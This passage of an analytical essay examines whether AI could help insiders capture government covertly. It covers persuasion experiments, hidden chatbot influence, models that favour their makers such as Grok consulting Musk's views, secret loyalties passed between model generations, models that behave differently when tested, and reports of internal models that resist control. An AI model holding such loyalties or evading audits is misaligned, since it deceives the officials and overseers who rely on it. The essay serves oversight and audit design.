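A model also cannot supply everything a lobbyist needs. Schneier and Sanders thought that people would still have to provide the money and the access to legislators, so AI would mostly strengthen those who already had both. This gives more reason to expect cheap AI labour to widen existing inequalities of influence than to expect a new group to take control of a government, provided that the group's opponents have similar models and enough time to use them.

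### Persuasion in the laboratory

AI might also help get a drafted clause adopted, by persuading legislators directly or by changing what their voters want. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction matters because a group that wants to steer policy secretly has to hide something from the people it influences.

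*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants with others who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

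The humans had a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
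|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average, even after the debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

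AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when a partner had made things up.

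The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. Only £1 was at stake, so the result may not carry over to decisions where people have more at stake.

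Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Does persuasion work in secret?

Participants in those conversations knew that somebody was arguing with them, though they could not be sure who. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden influence. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot,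 followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

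The result suggests that everyday chatbot use would be a weak way to shift public opinion secretly. If half of all voters used such a chatbot and it moved each of them by one point in the same direction, support for a policy would rise by half a point, which would matter only in a very close vote. To achieve this, the company would have to offer a biased product to millions of people, any of whom might notice the bias. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would build up over several years or fade, as the effects of the open conversations did.

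But the experiment does not show that arguments persuade less when the speaker hides their purpose. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The groups therefore differed in how much argument they heard as well as in whether they knew its purpose, and the difference in amount must explain some of the 20-point gap.

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot is more persuasive when its purpose is hidden. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Some of them first saw a card that said the chatbot was instructed to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues, while a simpler label had only a small effect. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps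 protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a short general warning before the conversation gives people some protection.

The best method for a group that wants to influence policy secretly may be to argue openly but hide its motive. For example, it could fund a chatbot that is presented as a neutral guide to a referendum but gives anyone who asks a long, fluent argument for one side. Users would get the whole argument, which seems to be what changes minds, without knowing who paid for it.

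Covert influence may also work better on people who have asked for a recommendation and have no firm view of their own. The Media Online's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One chatbot inserted undisclosed advertisements, for instance by suggesting a particular calorie-counting app to someone who wanted a diet plan. The advertisements influenced participants' product choices, and most participants did not realise that the chatbot was manipulating them. A congressional aide who asks a model how to word a technical clause is in some ways more like these participants than like a voter with settled opinions about the economy, which would matter a great deal if somebody had tampered with the model.

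A hidden goal can be hard to spot in what a model writes. In a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, researchers told the company's Gemini 3 Pro model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was given a hidden goal and told not to deceive, but it changed some people's beliefs even in the second case. The researchers found that how often the model used such tactics was a poor guide to how well it persuaded. Someone who searched its transcripts only for obvious manipulation could miss an effective campaign.

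### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Campaigns had a chance to use these methods on real voters in the 2026 midterms. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, sponsors spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, and Democrats won in a landslide. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli points out that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. The polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is only weak evidence about AI persuasion, since many other things affect elections and a generated video is very different from a 14-minute conversation.

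Text-message campaigns provide more useful evidence because they involve the kind of conversation that worked in the experiments. One Democratic firm sent over 3 million messages and had about 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly one for every 86 messages, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two to three of every thousand voters contacted.

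Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives this lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch also describes a more successful trial, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the human users, partly because they lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. However, the forum's users had come looking for an argument, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

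Anyone trying to capture a government could focus on persuading a few dozen legislators and staff instead of millions of voters. Legislators and their staff already meet with lobbyists and read what they send, but they expect lobbyists to want something, and they often know the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). None of these experiments tested AI on legislators, so its effect on them is largely unknown.

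Persuasive AI might also spread influence more widely, for example by giving a small charity as good an advocate as a large company has. Hackenburg and colleagues take this possibility seriously but add that the companies that supply the models could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to them, because these companies decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. If a model produced much better arguments against a data-centre tax than for it, the tax's opponents would have an advantage even if both sides used the same model.

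### Exclusive access

The AI models in these experiments were products available to other campaigns, so no insider had an advantage in persuasion or in drafting amendments. A company that kept a much better model for itself would have that advantage. Its opponents could still check its amendments and answer its arguments, but only with weaker tools.

There is certainly some gap between AI companies' internal models and the public ones. Anthropic already limits its Mythos model to selected partners. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Outsiders cannot test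 these models, so they can say little about the size of the gap. A group without money would be even further behind, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the strongest public ones by some months.

A lead of a few months matters more when the technology is improving faster. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, and that one company is six months ahead. Its models can handle tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as its rivals' models can. If progress speeds up for everyone and the doubling takes two months, a six-month lead means its models can handle tasks 2^(6/2), or 8, times as long. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows even more.

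This is why Hadshar worries that the leading AI project could pull away from its rivals once AI does AI research. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the heads of such a project could use AI systems skilled in strategy, persuasion and hacking for their own purposes, without the restrictions on the public versions. The three mainly worry about someone seizing a whole state, but a group that wanted only a few favourable laws could use the same advantage.

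There is some evidence that the speed-up has begun. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That alone does not show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, because they may be speeding up too. AI companies can also hire one another's staff, copy one another's methods and use one another's published models in their research.

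A wider gap in ability might also bring less political power than Davidson and colleagues fear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may come to automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of politics is open-ended. A model that can prove a difficult theorem may not be especially good at working out what a committee chair wants, and there is little data from which it could learn. Legislatures also keep their own schedules, so a company that can draft good amendments quickly still has to wait for the committee to meet.

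The disagreement is partly about how many people must change their habits before AI affects a decision. If AI must transform whole ministries, Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that it will take years. But a small group might only need one overworked minister to start relying on a very good AI adviser, which could happen in weeks. Slow adoption also protects the public less when insiders only want to block a law.

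Secret models have a drawback for their owners too. According to Axios, the companies' strongest internal systems have been hard to contain or control in tests. A group planning to influence a government unnoticed would take a large risk by relying on a model that sometimes didn't follow instructions.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small circle has sole access. A parliament's lawyers could then check laws using a model as strong as the one available to a company's lobbyists. But this conflicts with the safety argument for restricting access, since each additional user of a model that can break into computer systems might misuse it.

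### A state that lives on AI

The other mechanisms help insiders get what they want from a government that still has reasons to resist them. Economic dependence would weaken those reasons. Hadshar makes this point by comparing AI revenue to oil revenue. If a few companies paid most of the tax, ministers might lose more by annoying those companies than by annoying voters.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil revenue has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands. Another is that it can pay for larger security forces.

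However, countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways, and some were dictatorships before anyone found oil there. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil, and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, 2014) replied that the harm to democracy appears only from the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If that is right, the effect of oil income on democracy depends on whether the money goes directly to the rulers.

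The comparison with AI is complicated by who owns the resource. Gulf states own most of their oil, so the revenue frees rulers from depending on their citizens without giving much power to a private company. A government that taxed private AI firms would depend on those firms instead of its citizens, and the firms could threaten to move or stop investing. If the government owned the AI, the officials in charge would gain the most. Both arrangements would favour an AI elite, but its members would be different.

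Ireland is closer to the situation of a state that taxes private firms. In 2023 ten companies paid roughly half of its corporation tax, according to the Revenue Commissioners. Corporation tax brought in a little over a quarter of all tax revenue, so those ten firms supplied about one euro in every seven. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government, backed by a vote in parliament, appealed alongside the company and lost in 2024. The government said that Apple had paid what it owed under Irish law and that it wanted to defend Ireland's control over its own taxes. Those may well have been its real reasons, but a government that relied less on multinational companies might have been more willing to take the money. None of this was secret, and Ireland remained a democracy in which voters could have thrown out the government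 that made the decision.

The United States is far from depending on AI companies in this way. In the 2024 fiscal year the federal government collected about $4.9 trillion, some 84% of it from individual income taxes and payroll taxes and only about 11% from corporate income tax. Even if AI companies had paid all of the corporate tax, their share of revenue would have been much smaller than the shares Hadshar gives for oil, which are 30% in Norway and 70% in the Gulf states. To supply 70% at the current corporate rate of 21%, AI companies would have needed taxable profits of about $16 trillion, more than half of US GDP that year.

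These figures leave out some of the money that AI brings in, such as income tax on AI workers' pay and on gains from selling AI shares. They could also change quickly if AI replaced a large part of human labour, because the taxes that now provide most of the revenue would shrink as wages fell. A government could respond by raising the tax rate on AI profits or taking a stake in the companies, and would have good reason to do so before its dependence became severe. Its ability to do so afterwards would depend partly on how easily the companies could leave. They would still need land, electricity, courts and protection, which would give any host government some power over them.

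Dependence on this scale would be very hard to hide, since it would appear in the published budget years before it reached the level of the Gulf states. It might also make secrecy unnecessary. If everyone knew that a few companies paid for schools and pensions, a minister could openly drop a bill because those companies disliked it, and many voters might agree with the decision.

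## Could the AI that officials use be made to favour its makers?

American officials use a few commercial AI models to summarise documents, draft memos and write amendments. If someone secretly altered one of those models to favour its maker, the bias could reach thousands of offices. There is no public evidence that a company has done this to influence officials. Outside researchers have found that some models play down their makers' scandals, but could not tell whether anyone intended this.

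### How much officials rely on a few models

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, began offering AI models to federal agencies at nominal prices under the OneGov programme. GovExec (2025) reported that ChatGPT would cost each agency $1 for a year. GSA (2025) announced that Claude would also cost $1 and that Congress and the courts could use it too. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*.

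| Model | Price from August 2025 | Newest terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges, October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage charges, announced October 2026 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Original deal extended to 28 February 2027 |

The newest terms are in FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, and in Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). An agency that has arranged its work around a nearly free tool may find that tool hard to give up once the supplier charges for it.

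GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and its use by federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year.

Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. Use is much higher at some agencies. At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, more than 70% of staff actively use at least one AI tool, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov*. Good figures for the whole government may remain scarce, because agencies must now run their own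 annual staff surveys and none of the proposed common questions is about AI, as FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor* notes.

Agencies also publish lists of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Contractors were involved in building 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies said who had built them. Agencies must give details of testing and monitoring for any system that is the main basis for an important decision, but they left out some of this information for more than 85% of such systems in use. Many of these systems handle benefits, medical care or police work and never advise anyone on policy. Still, the missing information suggests that the government does not check its AI very closely.

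Congress uses the same commercial products. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff use chatbots to draft amendments, write speeches and prepare questions for hearings. In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted one of Claude's answers, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill. House guidance allows staff to use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. The Post found nobody who knew of a staff member being punished for breaking the rules, and most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules.

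The Senate is more cautious. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff may use three chat tools but no AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. The chat tools cannot open Senate files or email by themselves, so a biased tool could influence only its answers to staff questions. State legislatures often have fewer rules and fewer people. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation.

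House offices buy AI mostly from one company, OpenAI. The Next Web cites a CNBC analysis in which ChatGPT accounted for about 88% of the $113,740 they spent on named AI vendors in the year to March 2026. POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* puts OpenAI's share lower, at 72%, mainly because it also counts tools such as the transcription service Otter.ai. Neither breakdown lists Copilot, so both probably overstate how much the House relies on ChatGPT.

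Executive agencies write far more binding rules than Congress does, and have started drafting some with AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to write regulations.

### How advice steers a decision

A biased AI adviser can influence officials without lying. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes three ordinary points at which this can happen. When staff ask for options, the model has to list one first. When they ask what the evidence shows, it selects which facts to include. When they ask for a memo, it writes a first draft that may influence the final version even if they revise it heavily.

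Suppose an aide asks how to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. A model biased towards the AI industry could list a voluntary agreement first and a compulsory charge fourth. It could mention a study in which such charges drove investment away and leave out another that found no effect. Its draft might say that the government "could revisit" a charge in five years. Every statement could be true, and the aide could rewrite every sentence without learning about the missing study.

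Technical choices offer more room for this, because fewer readers understand their effects. TaxProf Blog (2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who ran the House's bill-drafting office until 2024, on the choice between providing money as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. He expects AI to miss those nuances. A $1,000 credit saves $1,000 for anyone who owes at least that much tax. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for someone taxed at 37% but only $120 for someone taxed at 12%. If a model suggested a deduction and nobody questioned it, most of the benefit could go to richer people, whether the model was biased or simply mistaken. Ballou's old office exists partly to catch such problems.

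The Foundation for American Innovation does not measure how strong these effects are. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues provides some evidence. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what those people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Officials have colleagues who review their work, which may limit such effects, but officials often work in a hurry.

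Human advisers are biased too, but their biases differ and may partly cancel out across a government. If hundreds of offices consult the same model, any bias in it can push them all in the same direction.

### Secret loyalty, open loyalty and accidental bias

A secret loyalty, like the one in the Apex story, is deliberate and undisclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses "principal" to mean the actor whose interests the model serves. The principal could be an AI company, an executive acting without the company's knowledge, a foreign state or a head of government.

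An open loyalty is one that users can find out about. A shopping assistant on a company's website may recommend only that company's products, and customers expect it to. Copilot in the House refuses to criticise parties or politicians, and it tells staff so when they ask. People who object to such limits can complain or use something else. Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with loyalties that companies document.

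A model might favour its maker by accident, for example because it learned from many articles that repeated the maker's press releases. Officials could get advice as bad as they would from a deliberately biased model, but this would not be hidden capture, because no insider would be steering policy. The distinction becomes less clear if the company discovers the bias, sees that it is profitable and quietly leaves it in place.

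Secret loyalties can also be narrow or broad. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger from a broad loyalty that a model uses its own judgement to pursue in many situations. IAPS thought that models at the time lacked the intelligence and awareness for a broad loyalty but might soon gain them, and models have improved a great deal since. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained to have narrow hidden loyalties. Questioning alone usually failed to reveal these loyalties, but inspecting the training data did reveal them.

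### Grok and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The programmer Simon Willison tested this by asking which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and telling it to answer in one word. Grok searched Musk's posts on X for Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and then answered "Israel" (Willison 2025, *Grok*).

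Grok did not do this every time. Another user who asked a similar question saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Grok readily repeated the instructions xAI had given it, and they did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when users asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

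On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) reports that xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The episode fits accidental bias better than a secret loyalty. Users could see the searches in the model's displayed reasoning, and anyone running a covert influence operation would probably have hidden them. But if a government department had been using Grok for political advice that week, the owner's opinions could have affected the advice without anyone at xAI planning it.

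An earlier change to Grok was deliberate. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it. By his account, one employee made a widely used model favour two powerful people until users noticed.

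### Do models favour the companies that made them?

In a matched-control test, researchers ask a model the same question many times and change only the interested party. If the model recommends approving a power-plant permit more often for its own maker than for an unconnected company, it is favouring its maker.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favour the companies that make them. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. They published their plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about other companies, by more than chance could plausibly explain. The study found no such evidence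 for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

The bias was strongest in xAI's models, which scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean a model gave entirely favourable answers about its own company and entirely unfavourable ones about all the others. Finke and Casper think 0.15 understates the bias, because no usable model could come close to 1. One of the stories they used was about Grok looking up Musk's views. When they asked a newer Grok model how they should change their dealings with xAI in response, it recommended no change and praised xAI for fixing the problem quickly. They chose this example because it was unusually favourable.

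The stories were real, so each company had different scandals, some probably worse than others. Statistical methods can correct for part of this difference, but the comparison is less clean than one in which only the company's name changes.

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a different result from a cleaner comparison. It asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) by 2035. The question came with a social media post that tagged one of six companies or none. Two of OpenAI's models gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

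*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives.

These results are compatible, because a model may defend its maker in a scandal without skewing a technical forecast in its maker's favour. None of the tests used the kind of memo an official would read, so the bias Finke and Casper found may not carry over to policy advice. The tests also don't show whether developers created the bias deliberately, produced it by accident through other choices, or failed to prevent a goal that the models developed on their own. Only deliberately created bias would be a secret loyalty. To identify the cause, investigators would need the company's training records or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

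### One memo in a hundred

A small bias could matter a great deal if enough officials used the model. Suppose a government's staff use one model to write 20,000 memos a year, and the model changes the recommendation in one memo in 100 to suit its maker. If officials follow half of those 200 altered recommendations, the model has changed 100 decisions. An official who read 50 memos a year would see an altered one about every two years, and would have no reason to think it was anything but a judgement call.

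But people can test a model in ways they could never test a human adviser. Suppose each test question asks for two policy options, one of which benefits a particular company. In half of the questions that company is the model's maker, and in the other half it is a similar company unconnected to the model. The testers count how often the option that benefits the company comes first in each half. If a fair model puts that option first 50% of the time, a model that moves its maker's option into first place in one extra answer out of 100 will put it first 51% of the time.

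The number of questions needed in each half, or arm, of the test is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, 0.50 and 0.51. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, so a fair model would fail the test by chance one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the test would catch a bias of this size four times in five. The answer is about 39,000 questions per arm, or 78,000 in total.

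At five cents a question, the whole test would cost about $3,900. A human adviser who spent ten minutes on each question would need more than six years of full-time work, and would realise what the testers wanted to know long before the end.

A larger bias is much easier to find, as the same formula shows.

| How often the favoured option comes first | Questions needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 50.25% instead of 50% | 628,000 |
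| 51% instead of 50% | 39,000 |
| 55% instead of 50% | 1,560 |
| 75% instead of 50% | 55 |

Choosing the right questions can therefore matter more than asking many. Suppose a model is biased only on data-centre permits, where it puts its maker's option first 75% of the time. Testers who suspected this would need 55 permit questions per arm to detect it. If they used general policy questions and only one in 100 was about permits, the average shift would be a quarter of a percentage point, and they would need 628,000 questions per arm.

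The questions also have to cover different policy problems. If testers reworded ten problems thousands of times each, they would learn a lot about those ten and little about the rest. If they tested 20 fair models at the 5% level, they should expect one to fail by chance. Finke and Casper used a standard correction for such chance failures.

### What such a test would miss

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. A company could also train it to be fair in exercises that look artificial and biased in real work. Testers can make their tests harder to detect by taking questions from real memos and mixing them with ordinary requests, but they cannot be sure that they have removed every clue.

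They must also test the version that officials use. xAI changed Grok's behaviour by editing its instructions, so a test result can be out of date the next day.

Changing the company's name would not reveal a bias that helps the whole industry. If a model opposed every tax on data centres, it would treat OpenAI and Google alike and pass the test. To find that bias, testers would have to compare taxes on data centres with similar taxes on, say, steelworks, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the two cases are comparable.

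Testers who only count which option comes first will also miss any facts the model left out. They could measure omissions too, but they would need a list of the facts that a fair memo should contain. They also can't test for every person or group a model might serve. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors did better when they knew whom a model served, but they still missed most of the loyalties.

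### Three safeguards

The easiest protection is to buy from several suppliers. The Office of Personnel Management gives every employee six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants staff to be able to switch to the best tool as the technology changes. Having several tools also lets an official making a decision that affects OpenAI get a second opinion from Gemini, since Google has no reason to make its model loyal to OpenAI.

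Busy officials rarely ask for a second opinion when the first answer looks sensible. Using several AI suppliers does not help much if they all want the same policy, or if one powerful customer pressures them all.

Auditors with access to training data could find things they would miss by only questioning the model. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors found it only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors have no more access than that team did. IAPS recommends filters to find suspicious training data and records of where the data came from, but considers these methods, and audits of the models themselves, far from mature. Companies also have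 commercial reasons to keep their data private, so auditors may need a law to get access. They would then have to confirm that the model they had examined was the one officials were using.

The Foundation for American Innovation's main proposal is about who should do the testing. The bodies that can now evaluate frontier models for the US government, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president or the officials they work for.

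The executive also has considerable power over the companies. It buys their products, licenses exports of the chips they depend on and decides whether to bring antitrust cases against them. Its dispute with Anthropic showed that it is willing to use this power. The foundation gives an older example, the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding the question, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. A company in this position might adjust its model to please the government without being asked. An evaluator with deep access to a model could also use that access to influence how the model behaves.

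The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in a new body or in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and answers to Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

This would deal with the conflict of interest in the executive, but it would not make the evaluator fully independent. The president's party often controls Congress, and its leaders might not welcome embarrassing results. The GAO can recommend changes but usually cannot order them. Giving more people access to a model's weights also increases the risk of theft. Publishing the results would help with the problem of partisan influence, because universities and newspapers could repeat many of the tests.

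Some of this work needs no new law. Working from outside the AI companies, Finke and Casper tested commercial models, which are the kind congressional offices mostly use. The foundation thinks AI companies might welcome regular outside audits, because a company pressured to add a secret loyalty could truthfully reply that the auditors would probably find it.

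## Could such a scheme be kept secret and hold together?

A long-standing objection to stories of secret rule is that large schemes need many helpers, and helpers talk, refuse or change sides. Even trying to recruit someone is risky. In the Ohio case, a consultant who was offered money went to the FBI.

Helpers also limit what a leader can attempt. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Tom Davidson pointed out that leaders who want to remove the checks on their power must find a justification their supporters will accept, because supporters have their own ethical standards. AI companies have depended on their staff in a similar way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

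### Replacing the helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that AI workers could replace the human helpers. A chief executive could replace engineers with AI systems that obey only the chief executive, then order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next. Eventually the company would supply the loyal models to the government, and no other human would know about the loyalty.

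In April 2025 the three thought it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, partly because it would take so much technical work. AI has since taken over much of that work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them.

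Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents that pursue goals of their own, but an executive who wanted to tamper with a model would also benefit from having so few human readers. Careful human plotters try not to leave records, but agents leave detailed logs of their work, and an investigator with access could search all of them. People also still make the major decisions at these companies, such as whether to release a model.

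AI could not replace everyone whom a hidden capture would involve.

| People | What the scheme needs from them | Could AI replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | To tamper with the model, or not to notice the tampering | Increasingly |
| Security staff | To overlook unusual access to models and training data | Partly |
| Officials | To trust the model's advice | Only if the government automates their jobs |
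| Legislators | To pass the clause, or to drop the bill that insiders dislike | No, while parliament keeps its powers |
| Judges | To uphold the resulting law | No, while the courts keep theirs |
| Auditors | To miss the bias, or never to get enough access to find it | Partly, if they rely on the company's own AI |

The engineers and security staff are most likely to learn the secret, and a company could replace them with AI without anyone's permission. The scheme only has to deceive everyone else. AI could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who know about the scheme, though nearly as many could still discover it.

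### How many people can keep a secret?

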